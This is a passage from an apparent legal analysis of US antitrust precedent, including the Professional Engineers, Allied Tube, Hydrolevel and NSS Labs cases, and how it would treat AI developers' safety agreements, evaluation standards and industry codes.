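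This was a serious argument, but no court decided whether it was true. The trial judge made no findings on it because he thought it legally irrelevant, and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that under the rule of reason a court asks only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. He called the society's defence a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, because the society was claiming that price competition between engineers was bad for the public. Congress had settled that question when it passed the Act, which rests on the assumption that a free choice between offers improves every part of a bargain, including "quality, service, safety, and durability".

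The Court also refused to make an exception for work that affects public safety. It reasoned that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act, because so many goods and services are potentially dangerous. The ban's breadth counted against it too, since it covered both simple and complicated projects, and both sophisticated and inexperienced clients.

Lawyers disagree about which test the Court used, but the better reading is that the safety defence failed under the rule of reason. Stevens discussed the defence in those terms, and the Court later described the case as one of the foundations of quick look. NSPE says the Court applied the per se rule, and the Court did condemn the ban on its face, without studying the market. The better reading makes the defence harder to use again, because if the per se rule had decided the case, a body that qualified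 for the rule of reason could still hope to raise safety there.

Each engineer may still refuse to bid, as Quinn (1980) explained to surveyors and mapmakers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, but the society cannot forbid others to bid. The Court also let the society ask the trial judge to approve a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

A state may impose a rule that competitors may not agree on among themselves. The American Society of Civil Engineers had faced a similar lawsuit over its own ban, which it defended as protecting clients and the public from price competition (ASCE, 2020). Yet a number of state licensing boards forbid engineers to take part in some public tenders decided on price (ASCE, 2012).

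### The case against weighing safety

A group of dentists tried a defence like the engineers' in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays before paying for treatment, to check that it was necessary. The federation forbade its members to send them. It argued that X-rays alone can mislead, so insurers who relied on them might refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the dentists. They were claiming that customers who got the information they wanted would make unwise and even dangerous choices, and the Court treated this as the same argument the engineers had made. The FTC had also found no evidence that patients received worse care when insurers used X-rays.

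*Alston* confirmed this approach. The NCAA had asked for more lenient treatment because its members exist to educate people. The Court replied that it does not excuse restraints on the ground that they "serve uniquely important social objectives", a phrase quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*. The Court said that an industry that believes it needs different rules should ask Congress for them.

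There are good practical reasons for this position. A judge has no obvious way to decide how large a price increase a small reduction in risk justifies. The companies asking for the trade-off often profit from it, and they usually know far more about the risk than the judge does. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about AI developers that agree to slow down for safety. One thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars courts and agencies from weighing other benefits against harm to competition, and worried that accepting safety as a defence would allow many other social goals as defences too. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third thought the existing rules could deal with the problem, perhaps through a standards body.

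### The case for weighing it

Supporters of a safety defence can argue from Stevens's own list that, if competition is supposed to improve safety, an agreement that gives buyers safer products has improved competition in the law's own terms. The court then does not need to trade competition for safety, because safety is part of what the companies compete to supply.

An agreement between competitors can help competition when buyers lack information. In *California Dental*, the Supreme Court cited George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, which argued that buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price for either. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and the average quality falls. Safety can disappear from a market in the same way. A developer that spends heavily on making its model safe gets nothing back if customers cannot tell the difference, so it has to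 raise its price and lose sales, or stop spending. If companies agreed on a common test that buyers trusted, the developer could charge for the extra work, and competition would improve safety.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* builds on decisions like this one. It argues that a professional body's ban on building unsafe AI could plausibly qualify for the rule of reason if the ban did not directly affect price or output and corrected a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge professionals' work. It does not claim that the ban would then be lawful. The output condition is difficult to meet, because a rule against building certain models limits what people may produce. AI companies would also struggle to present themselves as a profession, although their engineers might have more success.

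Two appeals courts have gone further than the Supreme Court. *Wilk v. American Medical Association* concerned doctors' long boycott of chiropractors, whom the association called unscientific. In 1983 an appeals court in Chicago allowed a "patient care" defence. The association had to prove that its concern for scientific method in treating patients was genuine, objectively reasonable and the main motive for the boycott, and that nothing less restrictive would have been enough. At the retrial, it proved that its concern was genuine, but not that the concern had been reasonable throughout the boycott or that a milder measure, such as informing the public, would have been inadequate. The association lost, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 1990.

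*United States v. Brown University* (1993) concerned an agreement among the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to give financial aid only to students who needed it. The universities also compared their aid calculations for students admitted to more than one of them, so that a family would pay about the same at each. The Department of Justice called this price fixing, and only MIT went to trial. An appeals court held that the trial judge should have given more weight to MIT's reasons. The agreement might have widened choice by bringing these universities within reach of poorer students, and improved education by making student bodies more diverse. The two sides settled before a second trial.

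These precedents give defendants only limited help. *California Dental* concerned advertising, and the Court decided only that the FTC needed more evidence. The medical association lost, and its special defence is hard to reconcile with *Professional Engineers*. No court finally approved the universities' agreement. Still, in all three cases judges were willing to consider arguments that an agreement might leave buyers better informed, better served or with more choice. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted against the engineers, wrote separately that some ethical rules might be important to a profession even if they had more than a trivial effect on competition.

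### Which safety arguments fit

The accepted arguments are that buyers will get something better or understand more clearly what they are getting, while the rejected ones are that buyers must not have something they would otherwise choose. The table applies this distinction to arguments that an AI standards body might make.

| Argument | Closest case | Likely reception |
|---|---|---|
| A common test lets buyers compare how safe models are | *California Dental* | Good, if developers remain free to offer more information |
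| A rule stops developers from making misleading claims about safety | *California Dental* | Good, unless it also stops truthful claims |
| People will use AI more if they trust it | *Alston* | Fair, but the body needs evidence of demand and a rule no stricter than necessary |
| Competition forces developers to neglect safety, so they must compete less | *Professional Engineers* | Poor |
| Customers would make dangerous choices if they could buy the model | *Indiana Federation of Dentists* | Poor |

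The fear of a "race to the bottom" on safety could belong in more than one row, depending on why the race happens. If careful developers lose sales because customers cannot see the care they take, the argument is about information, and a shared test addresses the cause. If customers can see that care and still prefer a cheaper or faster model, the developers are asking to overrule their customers, as the engineers did.

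Justice Byron White's dissent in *Board of Regents* made the strongest general argument for letting competitors stop such a race. He wrote that colleges left to compete freely would turn their players into professionals, even if none of them wanted to, because no college could trust its rivals to hold back. AI developers make the same argument when they say they would be more careful if their rivals were too. The majority accepted part of White's argument, agreeing that a college that alone refused to pay its players might soon stop winning. It approved of shared rules on who could play because they gave fans a kind of football they could not get elsewhere, but it rejected the television plan because it kept games from fans who wanted to watch them.

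A safety rule is easiest to defend if its supporters can show that customers buy more, or get more for their money, because of it. They can realistically find that evidence for a testing standard, but it is much harder to find for an agreement meant to keep a product off the market.

### Harm to people outside the market

The most serious risks from AI fall largely on people who did not buy the product. If a developer sells a model that helps a criminal build a weapon, the developer's other customers may be well informed and satisfied, but the victims had no say in the sale. Economists call this harm an external cost. Competition does not control it because the people choosing between products do not bear it, so an unregulated market will tend to produce more of the harmful product than is good for society.

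The assumption behind *Professional Engineers*, that free choice produces the best combination of price and safety, is weakest here. Felstead suggests that a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins when a model fails an evaluation.

But the engineers' case also involved danger to strangers, since a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired the engineer. The society had argued that its rule protected the public as well as the client. The Court recognised that engineers' work affects public safety and still made no exception. Developers could answer that Stevens did not consider harm to strangers as a separate problem, and that a bridge's buyer has a strong interest in keeping it up. They could also say that building codes and state licences already protected the public, whereas American rules for AI offer much less protection. These differences are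 real, but they are reasons for an exception that the Supreme Court has so far refused to create, and a trial judge is unlikely to create it.

Courts also hesitate to let a benefit in one market excuse harm in another. In *Alston*, the NCAA's rules hurt athletes and supposedly benefited fans, but the Court did not decide whether such a benefit could count because the athletes had not objected to the comparison. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), an appeals court said that benefits to restaurant customers could not justify harm to workers whose employers had agreed not to hire one another's staff. Benefits to people who are in no market at all are even more doubtful as a justification. European competition law leaves somewhat more room for benefits of this kind.

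American defendants will probably have a stronger defence if they can show that harm to outsiders also affects their customers. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model may have to compensate the people it injures, so it has an interest in reliable tests. A disaster caused by one developer's model might also drive customers away from all the others. The defendants would need evidence for either claim and would have to explain why a test or a warning was not enough. The NCAA also argued that it was protecting demand for tickets to live games, but the Court rejected the argument because the NCAA did so by giving viewers less to watch.

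## Technical standards that shut out rival products

A safety standard helps buyers avoid products that fail it, so some companies lose sales. If the standard is badly written or someone applies it dishonestly, a company may lose sales even though its product is better than its rivals'.

The National Fire Protection Association's National Electrical Code is a voluntary standard with wide influence. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1988 that many state and local governments copy the Code into law and many insurers require it. Testing laboratories normally refuse to label an electrical product that does not meet the Code, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors will not use such a product.

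The Supreme Court's view is that antitrust law allows competitors to set standards only on the understanding that the process will be "conducted in a nonpartisan manner offering procompetitive benefits". But every standard excludes some products, so a company whose product fails one has to prove more than its own lost sales. Three Supreme Court cases show what else it might prove.

### A gas burner without a seal

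In the 1950s, Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, a trade association, tested such products and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice, and the association rejected it both times. The company said its burner was safer and more efficient than approved models, and just as durable.

Radiant Burners sued the association and ten of its members: six burner manufacturers, two pipeline companies and two gas utilities. In its amended complaint (Radiant Burners, 1958), the company alleged that the association had no consistent, objective standards for its tests, and that rival manufacturers and the utilities had sat on the committee that decided whether to approve burners. It also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas to homes for use in unapproved burners, which would have left customers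 who preferred its burner unable to use it.

Two lower courts dismissed the case. The second reasoned that the public had not suffered, since people were still buying plenty of gas burners from other companies. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in a short unsigned opinion, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). It held that a conspiracy to withhold gas was by its nature a restraint the Sherman Act forbids, even if the victim was one manufacturer so small that its destruction would make little difference to the economy.

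The Court decided only that the complaint could proceed, so the case does not establish that the association's tests were unfair. Later judges have also read the case narrowly, as more about the refusal to supply gas than the refusal to grant a seal of approval.

### A letter on the society's stationery

If the water in a heating boiler falls too low, the boiler can overheat or explode. A device called a low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by shutting off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a smaller company, Hydrolevel, entered it in the mid-1960s. Hydrolevel's version used a fixed probe. Boiler water surges and bubbles, so its surface can briefly dip below the probe even when there is plenty of water. Hydrolevel therefore added a short delay before the shutoff. In early 1971 a large customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel.

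McDonnell & Miller then turned to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit whose boiler code 46 states had adopted, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get the answer no.

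Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter. An ASME employee passed it, as usual, to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who then answered a question he had helped to write. By calling his answer "unofficial", he avoided having to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The employee signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. Hardin had written that a device with a time delay could not ensure that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was wrong, because a probe placed high enough would still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller had its salesmen tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

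Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel's sales did not recover. After a newspaper reported on the affair in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared everyone. James's part in drafting the question became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

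Hydrolevel sued, and sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000, and the insurer, which by then belonged to the same parent company, settled for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The court entered a judgment of more than $7 million against it, but an appeals court found the amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation.

The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three, rejecting its argument that it should not have to pay for volunteers who had deceived it for their own employers' benefit. Five of the six justices held that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations by people who act with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably believe they speak for the body. Customers believed Hardin's letter because it came from ASME. The Court reasoned that if the body were liable only for acts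 it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing.

Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in his dissent that ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. He warned that one dishonest answer could bankrupt a non-profit, and that ASME might protect itself by refusing to answer questions. His fear was reasonable, but ASME had already found a better solution by publishing its interpretations, which led it to catch and correct some errors. The majority also noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation of the code that had reasonable support in health or safety.

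The decision matters especially for bodies whose members' employees do the technical work. In a 1973 memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his skill in "influencing the various code making bodies", and called this a planned strategy.

### A packed meeting

In 1980 almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building, was steel. A rival manufacturer began to sell conduit made of a plastic, polyvinyl chloride, and said it was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. But there was a scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire.

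The manufacturer asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic conduit in the next edition of the Code. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority of members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met other steel companies and sales agents to plan how to defeat the proposal. They recruited 230 new members to vote against it and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied signed up 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the group where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

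The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them. In the lawsuit that followed, the jury applied the rule of reason and accepted that Allied had broken no rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it found that Allied had subverted the association's process, harmed competition, and not used less restrictive ways of expressing its opposition. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages for lost profits, which trebling raised to $11.4 million.

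In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied argued that it was immune from antitrust liability because it was in effect lobbying the governments that would copy the Code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two, at least for the harm that the Code caused in the market without being adopted by any government, which was the only harm the jury had compensated. The Court declined to decide whether packing the meeting violated the Sherman Act, but it affirmed an appeals court's ruling for the plastic manufacturer. It also wrote that complying fully with an association's rules does not make a company's conduct lawful if those rules fail to stop members with a stake in the result from biasing it.

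Allied could have sent its engineers to argue that plastic was dangerous, and they might well have persuaded people. Instead, it recruited people to vote against plastic, so the result didn't depend on whether that argument was convincing. Plastic would have been ahead if the steel side had cast five fewer votes.

### When a refusal is lawful

Companies whose products fail a standard usually lose antitrust suits unless they can show manipulation of this kind. One example is *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Consolidated made sucker rods, the long steel rods that link a pump deep in an oil well to the machinery above it. Other manufacturers forged each rod from one piece of steel, but Consolidated screwed separate ends onto a shaft, which was cheaper. In June 1981 it applied for a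 licence to put the American Petroleum Institute's monogram on its rods. The institute, whose specification had barely changed since 1927, hesitated over the new design and did not grant the licence until April 1983, a week before Consolidated sued.

The court assumed that the delay might have been unjustified and still ruled for the institute without a trial. No buyer had to choose a rod with the monogram, and Consolidated had sold nearly 12 million feet of rods without it in 1981. The court also found no evidence of a conspiracy. The subcommittee that doubted the rods consisted of oil companies that bought them and had no reason to want fewer suppliers. The judges compared the monogram to a review in a consumer magazine, which may reduce a manufacturer's sales but leaves readers free to ignore it. If every company with a bad review could sue for treble damages, courts would end up reviewing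 engineering decisions, and fewer people would write standards.

The court also argued that the market corrects a body's mistakes, because buyers who try unapproved products and find them good will stop relying on the approval. This is plausible for sucker rods, since an oil company can put a few down a well and see whether they break. The argument is less convincing for rare disasters. A business that uses an AI model has no safe way to learn from experience whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon, so a mistaken evaluation could go uncorrected for much longer.

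The First Circuit also considered a dispute over voting in *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). Clamp-All made couplings that join lengths of pipe. They performed better in some respects than those of the institute's members, but their list price was typically four to five times as high. The institute had published a specification for its members' type of coupling and persuaded several plumbing authorities to accept it. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that this lowered the cost of finding out what a coupling was and whether it met local rules. If that hurt Clamp-All, it did so by giving buyers something useful. The institute also did not have to certify Clamp-All's different product.

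Clamp-All also complained about a subcommittee of the American Society of Sanitary Engineering. Clamp-All had proposed a standard that graded couplings by the water pressure they could withstand, which would have shown buyers what they got for its higher price. The subcommittee at first recommended a version with three grades. The institute then urged its members to attend the next meeting, where they were six of the sixteen people present, and the subcommittee switched to a single grade that both types of coupling could meet. The society never adopted a standard.

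Breyer saw nothing improper in this. A company in Clamp-All's position must show at least that its rivals used unfair means to block a standard that would have helped it, and urging members to attend and vote was fair. The institute's members knew about pipes and put forward their own proposal, whereas Allied had filled a room with people who mostly could not follow the discussion.

Clamp-All had itself benefited from a demanding performance standard in Massachusetts, which only its coupling met for several years. This gave it a monopoly there, and the institute's members said it had lobbied to keep their cheaper couplings out. Companies on both sides of a dispute over a standard often act out of self-interest, so a court can infer little from self-interest alone.

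### A standard for testing security software

The excluded company in the next case, NSS Labs, tested software that protects computers and phones from attack and sold reports comparing the products. In September 2018 it sued the security companies CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Most sellers of such software belonged to AMTSO. Testing companies, including NSS Labs, could also join, but the sellers outnumbered them.

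AMTSO had adopted a testing standard that May. The standard required testers to show their plans to the sellers in advance but did not prescribe any method of testing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*. NSS Labs alleged that the advance notice let sellers prepare their products for the specific threats in the test, so that customers would think the products safer than they were. It also alleged that the sellers had agreed to boycott any tester that did not follow the standard. In one email, a Symantec employee told AMTSO's members that his company would not deal with such testers.

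Sharing a test plan also has honest purposes, such as letting a seller notice that the tester has set up its product wrongly. An AMTSO board member told SearchSecurity (2019) that testing to the standard would give customers more assurance that the tests were fair.

In August 2019 the judge dismissed all the claims but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. Symantec had not disputed, at that stage, that the complaint described a conspiracy. ESET had disputed it, and the judge noted that ESET had voted against the standard at the centre of the alleged conspiracy. AMTSO had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members. The judge also refused to apply the per se rule because she found no case that applied it to this kind of standard setting. According to JD Supra's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, at the hearing she distinguished members' discussions of how to encourage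 adoption from any step to make the standard compulsory.

The U.S. Department of Justice had intervened to argue that a 2004 statute on standards bodies protected AMTSO only if its process balanced the different interests involved. The court did not rule on that argument (Competition Policy International (2019)). NSS Labs filed an amended complaint, then dropped the case in December 2019 while keeping the right to sue again (NSS Labs (2019)), so no court tested the evidence of a boycott. AMTSO then asked for its legal costs, but the judge refused (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant AMTSO's Motion for Attorney's Fees* (2020)).

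Shared AI evaluations raise almost the same questions. Developers that know the test questions can train their models to pass them, but they need to know something about the test to point out its mistakes. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would also decide how outside auditors earn certification. An auditor that lost its certification for insisting on surprise tests could complain much as NSS Labs did. Its case would be stronger if the developers had agreed with one another to hire only certified auditors.

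### Two disputes over mobile phones

TruePosition sold equipment that locates a phone by timing when its signal reaches several masts, so that emergency services can find a caller. In 2011 it sued Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, which favoured other methods. It alleged that the three companies had kept its technology out of the first 4G standards through employees who chaired working groups in 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards. The chairs had allegedly broken 3GPP's rules to delay TruePosition's proposals and speed up those of their own companies.

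A federal judge in Philadelphia dismissed TruePosition's first complaint in January 2012 because it did not plausibly allege an agreement between the three companies. TruePosition added more detail about what happened at the meetings, and that August the judge allowed the amended complaint to proceed. It included a claim against 3GPP for letting the chairs break its rules. A similar claim against AMTSO failed because NSS Labs could cite only an ordinary vote. TruePosition's case ended in settlements, so no court decided whether its allegations were true.

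The Department of Justice dealt with a dispute over eSIMs without going to court. An eSIM is a chip built into a phone that lets the owner change mobile operators without swapping cards. This makes it easier to leave an operator, but the operators controlled how their trade association, the GSMA, wrote the eSIM specification. After investigating, the Department concluded that the operators had used an unbalanced process to adopt rules that protected them from competition. One rule stopped an eSIM from actively using more than one operator at a time. Without that rule, a phone might have switched to whichever network was cheaper or had the better signal.

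The GSMA proposed a new process that gave phone makers and other companies a larger role in approving specifications. In November 2019 the Justice Department said in a business review letter that, given the promised changes, it did not currently intend to challenge the arrangement. The letter is not a court ruling, but it shows what worried the enforcers. Operators knew networks well and had good reason to help design the eSIM, but they should not have been able to outvote everyone else on how easily their own customers could switch to a competitor.

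### Patents in a standard

Patents can give one company control over a standard that other companies helped to write. Once manufacturers have built products around a patented technology, they cannot easily replace it, and the patent holder can charge much more for a licence. Standards bodies therefore usually ask members to disclose relevant patents and to promise to license them on fair and reasonable terms.

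A company that lies to a standards body about its patents or how it will license them may break section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolisation and does not require an agreement. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), an appeals court held that a deliberately false promise of fair licensing could be unlawful if the standards body relied on it when choosing the technology. The FTC had found that another company, Rambus, hid its patent plans from a body writing standards for computer memory. In 2008 a different appeals court ruled against the FTC because it had not shown that the body would otherwise have chosen a different technology. The court reasoned that if the body had only lost the chance to bargain for lower fees, the deception had not harmed competition.

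Members of a standards body risk collusion when they settle licence terms together. Manufacturers that jointly dictate what they will pay an inventor may be acting as a cartel of buyers. But joint bargaining before the final choice of technology can also make rival inventors compete on price. In a 2007 report, the Department of Justice and the FTC said they would usually judge such joint negotiation under the rule of reason. In 2006, the Department had cleared a safer method for VITA, which sets computer hardware standards. Each patent owner declares the highest fee it would charge, and members compare the technologies without negotiating fees as a group.

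### An AI evaluation that small developers cannot afford

Suppose a body run by the largest AI developers adopts a standard on biological weapons. Every new model must pass a test that costs $2 million, and its developer must be able to cut off users who misuse it. Insurers start refusing to cover businesses that use models that don't meet the standard. Each test costs 40 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer with sales of $5 million, but 0.02 per cent for one with sales of $10 billion. Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download and run, also cannot cut off people who use a copy on their own computers.

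The test's expense alone would not make the standard unlawful. If the test is costly because it needs scarce experts and secure laboratories, the small developer is in much the same position as Consolidated. The developer's case is stronger if the standards body ignored evidence that a cheaper test would find the same dangers, or if it requires the full test again after every trivial update. A court would also consider whether the members' own models have to pass on the same terms.

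The rule about cutting off users is more vulnerable, because it prescribes a method of control instead of a result. Hardin made the same mistake in his letter when he condemned a time delay without checking whether the whole device shut off the fuel in time. The body could instead require that a model give no useful help with weapons even after a skilled person has tried to remove its safeguards. Some open-weight models might still fail, since anyone with a copy can retrain it. But they would fail for a reason connected to the danger, and a developer that made its safeguards permanent could pass.

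Much also depends on whether buyers choose to follow the standard or the members agree to enforce it. If each insurer decides for itself to rely on the test, the standard works like the petroleum institute's monogram. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and rent out the computers on which smaller companies run their models. If the three agreed to refuse those computers to any model that failed the test, their agreement would closely resemble the utilities' alleged refusal to supply gas. The Supreme Court noted in *Allied Tube* that joint efforts to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what it should contain.

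The small developer's lawyers would then look for evidence of purpose in the members' emails and meeting minutes. Their case would be stronger if the rule on cutting off users appeared soon after an open-weight model began to win customers, or if a member's sales staff had proposed it. The members might answer, truthfully, that they feared biological weapons. That would count in their favour, but the jury in *Allied Tube* found the steel company liable even though it believed the company was partly sincere.

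## Codes of conduct, membership rules and collective refusals to deal

A self-regulatory body governs how companies behave and punishes breaches, whereas a standards body describes a product or a test and leaves buyers and sellers to act on it. The self-regulatory body may fine a member, publish its name or expel it. It may also tell the other members to stop dealing with the offender, or with an outsider that never accepted the rules.

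A group boycott is an agreement between competitors not to deal with a certain company, or to deal with it only on set terms. Each competitor could usually refuse on its own, but it would risk losing the business to a rival. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that a coordinated refusal does not carry that risk. Such a refusal is also easier to organise in an industry with few competitors.

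Some collective refusals are sensible. In 1954 the National Basketball Association suspended Jack Molinas, who had admitted betting on his own team, and its clubs would not employ him again. A federal judge upheld the ban in 1961 because a league has good reason to keep gamblers out of its games. Cases are harder when the rule also protects the members' own sales.

### Dressmakers against copyists

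In the 1930s, neither copyright nor patent law protected American dress designs, so a rival manufacturer could buy a new dress, copy it and sell the copy for much less. The leading designers and their textile suppliers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies.

The Guild ran something like a private legal system. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, held hearings to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those that supplied a blacklisted shop. More than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, over half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies. Retailers could hardly do without the Guild's members, who made more than 60 per cent of dresses wholesaling at $10.75 or more.

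The FTC refused to hear the Guild's evidence that copying hurt designers, shops and the public. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the FTC. The Court said that even if every state had made copying unlawful, competitors could not combine to punish it themselves. It called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and penalties. The designers had a fair grievance, but Congress had not given them the protection they wanted, and they were using their power over shops to get it.

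### A dealer who lost his telephone lines

Harold Silver traded bonds and shares in Dallas. He was not a member of the New York Stock Exchange, but he relied on private telephone lines to member firms for quick prices and trades. In February 1959, without warning him, the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect those lines, and it refused to tell him why.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said that the Exchange's order against Silver would ordinarily be a group boycott and unlawful per se. But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to police their members, and the Court accepted that this might sometimes require collective refusals to deal. The Exchange could therefore try to justify its order. It lost 7–2 because nothing could justify punishing Silver without telling him the accusation and letting him answer it. The Court reasoned that a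 body that has to state its reasons will find it harder to hide an anticompetitive one.

### When a boycott escapes the per se rule

For some years, lower courts read *Silver* to mean that an industry body broke the law if it expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest was a buying cooperative owned by about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest. In 1978 it expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without notice, explanation or a hearing. Northwest said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, but Pacific believed the other members resented its wholesale business, which competed with the cooperative.

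Pacific could still buy from Northwest's warehouse at the same prices as before, but it lost its share of the cooperative's profits, which had been worth about $10,000 a year. The Court sent the case back to be examined under the rule of reason. It held that the lack of a hearing did not matter by itself, because the Sherman Act does not require one. *Silver* had required a hearing only because the Exchange was relying on another statute to excuse conduct that was otherwise unlawful.

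The Court then described the boycotts that courts had condemned per se. The boycotters usually dominated their market. They cut a competitor off from something it needed to compete, such as a supply, a facility or customers, often by pressing others to join in. They also had no plausible argument that the refusal made anyone more efficient. A cooperative, by contrast, saves its members money by buying in bulk, and it needs rules about who may belong. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* describes boycotts between competitors as usually illegal per se, which has been too broad since 1985. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), however, the Court held that competitors who stop work to raise their own prices break the per se rule even without proof that they have market power. The lawyers in that case had refused to represent poor defendants until the city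 paid them more.

A plaintiff does not have to show that the exclusion would put it out of business. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers, forbade members to pass its news to nonmembers and made it very hard for a member's local rival to join. The Supreme Court struck down these rules in 1945, even though a rejected paper could buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press was the largest agency, and going without its reports put a paper at a serious disadvantage, which was a far greater loss than Pacific's.

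Fair procedure still matters after *Northwest Wholesale*, mostly as evidence. If a body told a company what it had done wrong, heard its reply and gave written reasons, a jury can check those reasons against the rule. If the body gave no reasons, the jury may believe the plaintiff's explanation instead.

### A state board run by dentists

An industry body might hope that government backing will protect it from antitrust liability. Under *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own decision to restrict competition. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state agency that competitors controlled. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists.

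In the 1990s, North Carolina's dentists began to offer teeth whitening. By about 2003, other people were selling it more cheaply at salons and in shopping centres, and dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the sellers and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although state law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have asked a court to decide, but it relied on its letters, which drove the sellers out of the market.

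The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates shares the state's immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of each decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be active in the market. It is not enough that an official could step in. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that states have long filled such boards with practitioners and that the board was plainly part of the state.

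Therefore, a state could not simply appoint AI developers' employees to a safety board and let them decide which rivals may operate. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to launch without government oversight would have even less protection, because it would have neither state supervision nor a statute like the one in *Silver*.

### Common rules for advertisers

The most important recent dispute over an industry code concerns online advertising. Most advertisers do not want their brands to appear beside pornography or terrorist recruitment. They leave much of the work of preventing this, known as brand safety, to the agencies that buy their advertising space. Six agency groups (WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, Interpublic, Dentsu and Havas) handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in American media buying in 2023.

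The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against Havas gives the fullest account of how the agencies developed common rules. In April 2018 the six agencies set up a group inside their trade association, and that September it published two documents. The Brand Suitability Framework graded content as low, medium or high risk and left each advertiser to decide how much risk to accept. The Brand Safety Floor described content that no advertiser should support.

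In June 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, which represents companies that buy advertising, created the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). All six agency groups joined, and GARM published its own version of the Floor and the Framework in 2020. In June 2022 it added misinformation to the Floor.

The FTC alleges that the agencies agreed to follow the Floor and stopped competing over brand safety. On this theory, the agreement first harmed the agencies' own clients, who lost the chance of better or cheaper tools for deciding where to advertise. Publishers whose content fell below the Floor, many of them conservative, lost revenue.

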